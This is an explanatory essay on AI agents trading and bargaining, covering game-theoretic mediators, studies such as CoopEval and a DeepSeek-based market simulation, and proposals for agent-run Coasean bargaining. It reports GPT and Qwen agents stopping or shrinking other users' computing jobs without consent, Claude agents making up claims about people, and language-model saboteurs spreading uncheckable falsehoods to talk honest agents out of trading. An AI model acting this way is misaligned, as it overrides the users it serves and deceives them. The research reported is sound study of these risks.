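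A marketplace can also make bargaining skill matter less. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. Project Deal's interviewer had asked people what they wanted for their belongings and what they would pay for other people's. A program could have matched those figures and split the difference, with no haggling and no advantage for Opus. But participants would then have had the usual reason to overstate their asking prices and understate what they would pay. The marketplace could deal with the race to reply first through a simpler rule, holding all proposals until a deadline and then delivering them together in random order.

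### Approval and complaints

None of these rules settles what happens when a deal goes wrong. Anthropic says it let agents trade without approval only for the experiment and doesn't recommend this for real use. Asking the principal to approve each purchase would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. It probably wouldn't have helped the owner of the folding bike, since $38 for a broken bicycle wouldn't have looked like a mistake.

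She would also have trouble finding someone to complain to. Her agent followed its instructions, the buyer's agent did nothing improper, and the marketplace only carried the messages. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide governing powers among different institutions, as existing markets do, so that someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents could appeal to an authority able to remedy the harm.

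## One shared mediator or one agent each: experiments with AI agents in social dilemmas

The participants in Project Deal were colleagues who would see each other again, and they met afterward to hand over the goods their agents had sold. Agents trading for strangers could promise goods and never send them, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma of two traders who swap by post. A security deposit solves this problem by making cheating expensive. Game theorists have also designed a mediator that imposes no penalties and that nobody has to use.

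### A mediator that plays for those who ask

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied a mediator that follows a plan announced in advance. Each player can let the mediator act for them or play for themselves. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, gives a plan for the prisoner's dilemma in which the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate. If only one delegates, it defects on that player's behalf.

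The table adds this option to the traders' game, with A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B cheats | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A is choosing between cheating and delegating.

- If B cooperates without the mediator, the mediator cheats for A, who gets 3, the same as by cheating directly.
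- If B cheats, the mediator cheats too, and A gets 1 either way.
- If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by cheating.

Delegating is therefore never worse than cheating, and it is better when the other trader delegates too. If B delegates with probability *q*, A gains an average of *q* × (2 − 1) = *q* by delegating instead of cheating. A is therefore better off delegating whenever *q* is above zero, as with a deposit in an information escrow.

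The plan works because the mediator cheats for anyone who delegates alone. If it cooperated for A instead, B could cheat and earn 3 while A got 0, so delegating would be no safer than cooperating.

Even with a good plan, both traders may go on cheating. If A is sure that B will cheat, A gets 1 with or without the mediator and has no reason to switch, and the same is true of B. Both traders cheating is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own choice. This equilibrium is fragile, because a trader loses nothing by delegating in case the other does too. But if the mediator charged a fee of 0.1, A would need to believe there was more than a 10% chance of B delegating to make it worthwhile. A mediator that few people expect others to use could end up like Nebraska's settlement escrow.

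Once both traders delegate, neither can gain by leaving, and no joint change of plan would give both of them more than 2. Game theorists call this a strong equilibrium. Mutual cheating is not a strong equilibrium because both traders would gain by switching to cooperation together. In larger groups, a few members might conspire against the rest. Tennenholtz reports that if all *n* players are in the same position, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff and withstand conspiracies of up to *k* players whenever *n* is divisible by *k*! (1 × 2 × … × *k*). Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so in principle a mediator could protect it against conspiracies of up to five members.

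Two separate promises would be less reliable than one shared plan. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two players who each commit to matching the other's move, which leaves the outcome undetermined. Two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50 cannot both keep their promises. The mediator avoids both problems because its plan sets an outcome for every combination of choices.

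### Do language models use it?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested mediators and other ways of encouraging cooperation on six language models. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, and labelled the moves A0 and A1 to make famous games harder to recognise. Every model played with every other in four games:

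- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the traders' game.
- In a public goods game, three players could each put one point into a pot, which grew by half and was then shared equally. Each contributor got back only half a point from their own contribution, but if all three contributed, each ended with 1.5 instead of 1.
- In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest more with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. They got 10 each if both cooperated and 4 each if neither did.
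- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, each earned that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earned the lower price plus 2, and the other earned the lower price minus 2. Each therefore wanted to undercut the other, until both were down to 2.

In some versions, the models played repeatedly with the same partner. In others, they changed partners each round and could see each new partner's record. In the mediation version, each model proposed a plan for a mediator, and each player voted for every plan it approved of. The plan with the most votes won, and each player then decided whether to delegate to the mediator.

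Contracts went through the same kind of vote. A contract attached a payment to each move and took effect only if everyone signed. In the traders' game, a contract that makes a cheat pay the other trader 2 would be enough to make cooperation the better choice whatever the other trader does. Against a cooperative partner, cheating would yield 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating would yield 2. Against a cheat, cooperating would yield 0 + 2 = 2, while cheating would yield 1.

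In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
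| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, mediation, contracts, repeated play and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation among rational players, provided that further rounds are likely enough in the arrangements that depend on them. The differences in results therefore mostly reflect how well the models used each arrangement. Records of past behavior helped surprisingly little. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. This is a bad sign for marketplaces that plan to rely on ratings to keep AI agents honest.

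### When better models spread

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps in which users moved to the models that earned more. With no arrangement in place, this made outcomes worse, because the other models exploited GPT-4o, the only one that often cooperated, and it died out. With mediators or contracts, the models that cooperated under the new rules earned more, so they spread.

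No model learned anything in this simulation. The score of 1.00 is for a population from which the models that handled mediators badly had largely disappeared. Real users might keep a weak model because it is cheap, in which case 0.70 may be more realistic.

Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen 0.58, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Weaker models also proposed worse plans. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of proposals made delegating an equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, largely because of plans from GPT-4o and one other model in each game.

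Contracts were easier for these models because the best move is usually obvious once everyone has signed a good one, whereas mediation requires a player to work out what the mediator will do in each case. In the stag hunt, however, where players only need to know that others will join in, contracts were the only arrangement that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, one of the six models, classify the reasons the players gave. Most concerned the players' own payoffs and the game's equilibrium. This is encouraging in one respect, because cooperation did not depend on the models being kind. But "cooperation" here means only that the players do well. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices up at their customers' expense.

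### A market that elects its mediator

The games in CoopEval lasted a few moves, while *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated 200 rounds of trade among 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each of the other goods earned 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. An agent could also accept a partner's goods and send nothing back.

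At the start, the agents proposed and elected a mediator. In each later trade, each side chose whether to delegate to it. If both did, the mediator applied the elected rule, such as completing the trade on the agreed terms, and neither could cheat. Ng and Shen compared this market with seven others and added saboteurs that always cheated. Four arrived in round 51, four in round 101 and eight in round 151. The table shows the average honest agent's total gain.

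| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Elected mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

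Contracts did worse than having no formal arrangement, although they had been the most successful option in CoopEval, probably because they took more work to use in the market. In CoopEval, agents agreed on one contract for the whole game in a single vote. In the market, they had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each trade, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market that had only messages. Market agents met the same neighbours repeatedly, so most already had a reason to behave, and contracts added work to trades that would have gone well without them.

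Gains were spread less evenly under the mediator than under the regulator. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone gains equally, the mediated market scored 0.221 and the regulated one 0.068.

Ng and Shen then gave the saboteurs a language model and tried six versions of their instructions. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%. The saboteurs would mention a real trade and add a claim nobody could check, such as that a trusted partner was saving its best terms for someone else. In rounds 51–100, trades between honest agents were 28.5% lower than with the simpler saboteurs. A mediator that guarantees delivery can't help agents who have been talked out of trading.

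These figures come from a single run of each market. One version of the saboteurs' instructions appeared to raise honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs gave the others more opportunities to trade, but chance could also produce a difference of that size. If so, chance could also account for much of the mediator's 15% lead over the runner-up.

### One agent for everyone

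A mediator in these games only has to follow a short plan, but sharing out a clinic's appointments takes judgement. One agent could do it for all the patients, or each patient could have their own agent. Paliskara and colleagues compared the two approaches in 77 scenarios across four settings, usually running each scenario 20 times. Each user had a separate request, the users had no common goal, and the resource was always too small to satisfy everyone.

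In the first setting, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In the second, four programmers wanted their corrections included in a software release before a deadline. In the third, a clinic's urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full, so an agent had to reschedule a routine patient. In the fourth, groups of friends or travelers placed a joint order or booking in which one person had a particular request, such as only a side dish.

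The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. For the first two settings, the percentages are shares of the best possible result. For the clinic, they show how often the urgent patient was seen in time and the routine patient got a new appointment. The separate agents could message each other.

| Setting | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with the best remedy |
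|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% | better than one agent in groups of four and eight |
| Software release | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

In the group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Lack of communication explains only part of the gap. Without messages, separate agents sharing the computing budget achieved 7% and 2%. In the clinic, however, Opus agents did better when they could not message each other (81.0%, against 69.5% in comparable runs with messaging), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

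A bigger problem was that no agent took responsibility for the whole task. In groups of four researchers, 66% of Sonnet agents did something during the night, compared with only 10% in groups of 16. In 80% of the cases where Opus agents in the clinic failed a patient whose details had arrived in pieces, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but none had made the appointment.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually produced more value for the group, but the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk probably wouldn't consider it cooperation.

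Group orders often went wrong because of timing. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of runs it ordered before the message reached its working context. More than half of the runs with Claude agents also included a made-up claim about someone, although Paliskara and colleagues could not show that these claims made the results worse.

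### What separate agents were missing

The remedies suggest that people can keep their own agents without losing much. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. For the software release, telling Opus agents the release manager's order of priority was enough, but Sonnet agents also needed an instruction to drop the last correction. In the clinic, clear rules about booking urgent patients were enough.

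Putting a lead agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference to group orders. When agents were blocked from ordering until they had read their messages, 73% of previously failed orders succeeded with Opus and 62% with Sonnet, compared with 46% and 30% when the same orders were simply run again.

The clinic comparison favors the separate agents, because the single agent did not receive the extra rules, which might have improved its results too. Even so, the results show that much of a shared agent's advantage came from having clear priorities, which separate agents can also follow.

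Separate agents can also fail because they reason too similarly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services. Eight requests could have succeeded, but the groups left some capacity unused. In two models, groups did better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. So if everyone in a market uses the same model, a little randomness may prevent some of the crowding that a coordinator would otherwise have to resolve.

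### Choosing an agent is also a game

People affect one another before their agents meet. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* imagines two countries whose parliaments send representatives to play for them, and notes that war remains possible even if both representatives are brilliant strategists. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that choosing an agent is itself a game, and that a mediator should sometimes intervene at that stage.

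In their invented example, two firms pick agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Firm 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the deal slightly more valuable but gives Firm 2 a larger share. Firm 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Firm 1: strong | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 2: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Firm 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
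| **Firm 2: strong with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Firm 2: cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other firm does, Firm 1 earns more with the cheap model, and Firm 2 earns the most with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would earn more if they used strong models and no tool.

If the platform bans the tool, both firms still choose cheap models, and their total rises to 8.47. Firm 1 gets 4.62, but Firm 2 gets 3.85, slightly less than the 3.90 it had before, so it would be right to object. If Firm 1 paid it 0.10 in compensation, both would be better off than before the ban.

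A voluntary mediator could avoid leaving either firm worse off. If both firms delegate, it could pick strong models without the tool. If only one delegates, it could pick the cheap model for that firm, with the tool if that firm is Firm 2. Both firms would then gain by delegating, with payoffs of 3.91 and 4.23, though Firm 1 would gain only 0.01. The total would be 8.14, so requiring everyone's consent lowers the total by 0.33 in this example compared with the ban.

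Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from real bargaining games between 13 language models. If free to choose any model, the two sides would settle on different versions of Claude. Restricting both sides to a selection of Gemini models raised the total payoff by about 11%. The selection had to leave out one older Gemini model, because both sides might have chosen it and ended up worse off than with no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models and offering vouchers for following the advice raised the total by about 30% before subtracting the vouchers, which were worth about a third of that gain.

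### Who chooses the plan

In the prisoner's dilemma, it hardly matters who writes the mediator's plan, because both players want the same one. In other games, players often want different plans. Madmon and Tennenholtz give the example of two firms whose agents must use the same format to communicate. If both agents use ordinary language, Firm 1 gets a payoff of 5 and Firm 2 gets 3. If both use a structured format, the payoffs are reversed. If the formats don't match, each firm loses 2.

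A mediator can bring about either result without paying anything. It could promise a bonus of 8 to whichever firm uses ordinary language when the other does not. Each firm then does better using ordinary language whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator never pays the bonus. The same promise for the structured format would lead both firms to use that instead. The total is 8 either way, so a mediator that aims only to maximize the total has no reason to prefer one format, but its choice decides which firm gets 5. If it tossed a coin and recommended the same format to both, each firm would get an average of 4.

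A platform that makes this choice may have interests of its own. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that commercial agreements might limit a platform to a single provider's models. A ban on a tool also hurts its maker, which has no part in the negotiation. They suggest counting such outsiders as players and publishing the reasons for the mediator's rules.

Participants can instead vote on the mediator, which worked well in CoopEval. In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70–90% of the time. Each mediator also had to make the same move for everyone who delegated to it, which ruled out the most obvious favouritism. But the agents wrote the proposals and voted on them without consulting anyone. A person whose agent votes for a mediator should at least be able to see what the mediator will do with their money.

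### One agent with several principals

A single agent that runs a shared budget can't give everyone what they want when their wishes conflict, whereas a lawyer can usually refuse to represent two clients who want opposite things.

Suppose three researchers share a budget of 100. Ines has a job that needs 60 and is worth 12, Jon has one that needs 30 and is worth 5, and Kai has one that needs 30 and is worth 4. An agent that maximises total value runs Ines's and Jon's jobs, for a total of 17, and Kai gets nothing. An agent that splits the budget equally runs Jon's and Kai's jobs, for a total of 9, but Ines's share is too small to run hers.

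Paliskara and colleagues measured how evenly agents treated their users with the Jain index:

evenness = (sum of users' results)² / (number of users × sum of squared results)

The index is 1 if everyone does equally well, and 1/*n* if only one of *n* users gets anything. If a finished job counts as 1 and an unfinished one as 0, both ways of sharing the budget score 2²/(3 × 2), or 0.67. The index shows that somebody has lost out, but not whether that should be Kai or Ines. The principals have to decide that themselves, preferably before they know whose job will be the least valuable.

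Ranking by value also gives Kai a reason to exaggerate his job's urgency. The users in these experiments had scripted requests, so nobody tested how a shared agent handles exaggeration. Giving each researcher a fixed monthly allowance of priority would discourage false claims, because each urgent request would use up part of it. But researchers with many urgent jobs would get the same allowance as those with few.

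Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could promise to leave nobody worse off, or give extra weight to large individual losses. In the computing budget case, using one agent for everyone roughly doubled the total, a large enough gain to keep such a promise. But a higher total doesn't ensure that each user gains. For example, Kai might have finished his job if his own agent had started it early while the others did nothing.

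The mediator in the prisoner's dilemma respects its principals by announcing its plan and letting anyone decline. A shared agent can also announce its plan, by telling users how it will rank their requests, and can explain afterwards why it dropped one. But users can't always decline, because a patient, for example, may have no other clinic to go to. A personal agent that can question the shared agent's decision would protect that patient better. This is possible in the arrangement where a lead agent sets priorities and each user still has their own agent.

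## Proposals for AI agents to bargain for whole populations

The group of researchers who shared a computing budget had at most 16 members, but some people hope that AI agents could one day strike deals about noise, traffic and pollution among everyone on a street, or in a whole city.

These proposals start from an argument that the economist Ronald Coase made in 1960. Suppose a music venue would gain 900 by playing late, and its only neighbour would lose sleep worth 800 to her. If she has a right to quiet, the venue can buy her consent for between 800 and 900. If the venue has a right to make noise, she would pay up to 800 to stop it, which isn't enough. The music plays either way, and the right only determines whether the venue pays her. Playing late is the efficient result, meaning the one with the largest total gain.

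The Coase theorem holds that if rights are clear and bargaining is free, the parties will reach an efficient result by themselves. According to FindLaw, George Stigler first stated it formally in 1966, and others have since worded it in many ways. Some versions also require perfect information, which matters a great deal.

Real bargaining has transaction costs, which are the effort and money it takes to find the people affected, agree terms and enforce them. The owner of a venue with 40 neighbours would have to negotiate with each of them, so it is usually easier for the council to set a closing time.

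### A price for driving down your street

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Everyone would have an agent that had learned their preferences in detail, for example, that they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays.

Suppose a delivery truck is about to drive down a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent asks a high price for allowing diesel fumes, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay the residents a "clean air fee" or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or even pay to clear the road. Krier used to live in a part of London that closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. Under his scheme,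 a taxi driver could pay to drive through.

The same approach would apply to a developer who wants to put up an ugly building. The developer's agent would look for a price that every homeowner would accept, and the project would go ahead only if it was worth that much. Krier doesn't want to settle everything with money, and suggests that agents could switch to a vote in which everyone counts equally for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.

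The state would still define property rights, enforce contracts and punish crimes, because a clean air fee is worthless if the delivery company can refuse to pay. It would also forbid some things outright. Krier accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a deadly pathogen.

### Cheaper deals and more junk

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make a more cautious forecast. They expect agents to make it much cheaper to search, bargain and write contracts. An agent doesn't get bored, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them early, for example discussing a summer rental 18 months ahead.

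Agents could also ask questions that people avoid. A job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions. If all applicants commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question, the employer learns nothing about any of them from the question. Each agent then passes on only the answers that matter to its applicant.

But some of the effort that AI removes was useful. Writing a job application takes work, so it shows an employer that the applicant is at least fairly interested. When applicants can use AI to write applications with almost no effort, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to pick out the right person. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, and expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free, such as posting on social media. A resident's agent in Krier's city might face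 a similar flood of requests from builders, venues and delivery firms.

Firms might also respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely remain. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall. One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has an interest in how agents shop, though the chapter gives only the authors' own views.

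### Britain's Scaling Trust programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is paying for some of the technology such a system would need. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) uses Krier's example of the polluted street and points out that nobody would draft a contract over two pence worth of fumes. The programme leaves the AI industry to make agents capable and loyal, and focuses on how agents that don't trust each other can deal safely.

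These proposals largely involve cryptography and secure hardware. An agent might prove a claim about someone's health without showing the medical record. It might also bind itself to a future action, or prove that it has deleted what it learned. A person could then show a lender their financial history and know that it had been deleted after the decision.

ARIA has nearly £50 million for the programme and is funding open-source tools, basic research and a testing ground called the Arena. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page describes the Arena as a physical space where agents will run small organisations that trade and sell real products, while rival teams earn rewards for exposing their weaknesses. It is due to open in early 2027, so there are no results yet. ARIA plans to score agents on completing their tasks and keeping their principals' secrets. In one possible challenge, agents would find what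 their private data had in common without revealing anything else.

### Forty neighbours

An invented example shows what bargaining can and can't do when agents exchange messages instantly and for free. The venue still gains 900 from late music, but it now has 40 neighbours who each lose 20, or 800 in all. Each has a right to quiet, so the venue needs everyone's consent. A deal is possible because the venue could pay each neighbour up to 22.50 without losing money.

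| What the neighbours' agents claim | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All claim 20 | 800 | A deal, with 100 left over to share |
| All claim 24 | 960 | No deal |
| 39 claim 20 and one claims 120 | 900 | A deal, but one neighbour takes all the gain |
| 38 claim 20 and two claim 120 | 1,000 | No deal |

An agent that claims 24 is asking for a little more than its principal's loss, as most sellers do. But if all 40 agents exaggerate by this much, together they ask for more than the venue has. An agent that claims 120 is holding out. Once everyone else has agreed, its principal's consent is worth as much as the whole deal, so every agent has a reason to sign last.

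Free riding becomes a problem if the venue has the right to play as late as it likes and late music is worth only 600 to it. The neighbours could pay 15 each to stop the music, and each would gain 5. But a neighbour whose agent says she doesn't mind the noise pays nothing and still gets a quiet night if the others raise the money. The others can cover for up to ten free riders by paying as much as 20 each. If there are 11, the remaining 29 neighbours can raise at most 580, which is too little to stop the music.

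### Why it gets harder with more people

If everybody knew that each neighbour lost exactly 20, the venue could offer each of them 22.50 and refuse to haggle. But only the neighbours know how much the noise bothers them. Suppose each is equally likely to be tolerant and lose 10, or sensitive and lose 30. The average loss is still 20, and late music is worthwhile about 96% of the time.

This causes no difficulty when there is a single neighbour and the venue gains 22.50. The venue offers 15, which a tolerant neighbour accepts and a sensitive one rightly refuses. The tolerant neighbour has no reason to pretend to be sensitive, because the venue would not pay 30 and she would get nothing.

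With 40 neighbours and a gain of 900, a tolerant neighbour risks little by pretending to be sensitive. Claiming 30 instead of 10 changes whether the music looks worthwhile in less than 3% of cases. In the rest, the higher claim either brings her another 20 or makes no difference. To make honesty worthwhile, the venue would have to pay tolerant neighbours an average of about 29.40, nearly as much as the 30 that sensitive ones need. Payments to all 40 neighbours would then total about 1,190, which is more than the 900 the venue has.

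If every neighbour can refuse the deal and nobody else puts in money, even the best possible rule lets the music play only about 2% of the time.

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement, where each person's gain or loss is known only to them and independent of the others'. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that approval is efficient.

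In *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, Neeman (1999) explains how the problem depends on who holds the rights. If each resident can veto a polluting factory, residents overstate the harm to get more compensation. If the factory has a right to pollute and residents must pay it to stop, they understate the harm to pay less. In both cases, lying becomes less risky as the town grows, because each person's answer has less effect on the outcome.

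Faster and cheaper agents don't change this, because the 2% figure is already based on bargaining that costs nothing. The deal fails because each neighbour knows something the others don't and can profit from misreporting it, and an agent that serves her well will misreport it for her.

Economists had already raised the issue for bargains between two people, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem on buyers and sellers. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, points out that the Coase theorem is important only if efficient negotiation is likely. Where it isn't, a government could get an efficient result by imposing a scheme, but one side might end up worse off than with no agreement.

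Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, replies that the problem is bargaining power rather than pollution or noise as such. An apple-grower who is the only customer for a beekeeper's pollination can gain by offering too little. With many growers and many beekeepers, no one can move the price much, and simple private contracts come close to the best result. This works without government help if beekeepers can control which orchards their bees visit.

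If the bees go wherever they like, a grower can refuse to sign a contract and still benefit from the pollination. Maskin proposes giving beekeepers a legal right to charge everyone who benefits. In his example, about three-quarters of the growers who sign, chosen at random, pay a fee. Those who don't sign pay the same fee for certain, so everyone prefers to sign.

His distinction helps show where Krier's idea is most promising. Agents could probably run a good market in parking spaces, because a driver who doesn't pay doesn't get one. Late music and diesel fumes would probably be harder to handle, because they reach everyone on the street, whether or not they have signed an agreement.

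### Krier's answer to the hold-out

Krier anticipates that a neighbour might demand an absurd price, so he suggests that homeowners join a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single offer. Because everyone receives the same amount, he argues, overstating a figure could prevent a deal but couldn't increase the payout.

If everyone must agree and all are paid the same price, that price has to satisfy the most demanding member. Suppose a club's music disturbs 40 neighbours, of whom 39 would accept 10 each and one needs 30. The noise does 420 of harm, but paying everyone 30 would cost 1,200. The neighbour who needs 30 can also push the price up by claiming to need more. The club could prevent this by fixing the payment at 22.50 in advance and asking each neighbour only for a yes or no. Nobody would then gain by lying,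 but a single neighbour who needs 30 could block the music. If each neighbour is equally likely to need 10 or 30, the chance that all 40 would accept is about one in a trillion.

Krier proposes two further safeguards. People who keep making extreme claims would lose voting weight or pay a regular tax on the value they claim. Groups that block a project would have to compensate the wider public for the benefits it loses, such as lower rents.

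These would discourage exaggeration but also weaken the right to refuse. At a tax of 5%, a neighbour who honestly claims 30 pays three times as much as one who honestly claims 10, so the people who suffer most from the noise pay the most to keep their quiet. More housing may justify this, but the bargaining is no longer fully voluntary.

### Proof, promises and learned preferences

ARIA's tools could leave less room for lies by letting agents prove some facts. A family could prove that a child has asthma, and a sensor could prove how loud the music is in a bedroom. It is harder to prove how much the noise bothers someone, because there is no record to check. Proof can also help the hold-out. If the venue's accounts prove that late music is worth 900, they also show the most a neighbour's agent can demand.

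Binding promises help more against holdouts. If the venue can commit to offering 22.50 each and negotiating no further, an agent that asks for 120 gets nothing. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* shows that someone dealing with many parties can reach an efficient result by making each deal depend on everyone's messages and threatening the harshest possible punishment for anyone who deviates. But this works only if each person's choice affects the outcome. With a little random noise and enough people, individual choices no longer do, and the inefficiency returns.

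Unanimous agreement is hard to reach even among honest agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of refusing a good offer by mistake, 40 agents will all accept about two-thirds of the time. With 400 agents, this falls to about 2%.

Agents might instead learn what people want from how they behave. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that notices its user likes houses near parks before the user does. If a mediator knew everyone's preferences, Mailath and Postlewaite's result would no longer apply. But a personal agent can learn that its principal would lose only 10 and still claim a loss of 30. The knowledge helps the group only if a neutral party receives it, and the neighbour then gives up her privacy and her bargaining position.

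A mediator can sometimes work out a person's preferences from what others report. If her neighbours on both sides say the music keeps them awake, it probably keeps her awake too. Mailath and Postlewaite assumed that each person's loss is independent of the others'. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that dropping this assumption can reverse their result. In Pesendorfer's model of a polluting plant, the problem eases as the number of residents grows, and a large town can reach the efficient decision.

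Persuading the residents to accept his scheme would be hard, though. In the simplest version, people who are harmed receive money only if every resident reports harm. The average payment covers their loss, but in a large town they would almost always put up with the pollution for nothing and have only a tiny chance of receiving an enormous sum. Someone would also need to have enough money to pay it.

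### Dropping the veto

A simpler answer is to stop requiring everyone's consent. Suppose the venue pays each neighbour 22.50 if enough of them vote for late music. Tolerant neighbours would gain 12.50 overall and vote yes, while sensitive ones would lose 7.50 and vote no. Nobody can do better by voting dishonestly.

With these numbers, the music is worthwhile whenever at least 15 of the 40 neighbours are tolerant. A threshold of 15 votes would approve every worthwhile deal and no others, and the venue could always afford it. But as many as 25 people could lose sleep against their will and be paid less than that sleep is worth to them. A threshold of 36 votes would protect more of them but would almost never be reached.

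Neeman suggests dividing the rights instead. The venue might be free to play until 11 but need consent to play later. A bargain could then go either way, with the venue paying to play until 1 or the neighbours paying it to stop at 10. A neighbour who doesn't know which to expect can't tell whether to exaggerate her loss or play it down, so she has less reason to do either. In Neeman's model, such a division can lead to an efficient voluntary agreement, even in a large town. Where no division achieves this, a well-chosen one still keeps the necessary compulsion small.

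Someone still has to set the dividing line at 11, and the best place for it depends on how people feel about noise. Neeman notes that a range of lines will work, so lawmakers don't have to get it exactly right.

Ordinary regulation also overrides people's wishes, so a council's closing time is a fairer comparison for Krier's scheme than perfect bargaining. A council that bans late music to protect the neighbours forgoes a gain of 100 in the original example without compensating the venue, while one that allows it leaves the neighbours uncompensated. A vote with compensation could well improve on both. Krier expects agents to start with small matters, such as the office thermostat or household chores. The theory gives the least cause for worry in these cases because each person's answer still affects the result.

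### Rich streets and poor streets

A system based on prices gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose households on a rich street would want £1 each to put up with a truck's fumes, and households on a poor street would take 20p because they need the money. The truck will use the poor street, even if more children there have asthma, and the deal will count as efficient because both sides agreed to it.

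Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs cash now, and that who starts with which rights affects who ends up richer. He would begin with the rights that courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics. He also expects agents to help poor people organise. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for a factory's emissions, which today might take years of campaigning. This would strengthen their position, though they may still settle for less than a rich suburb would.

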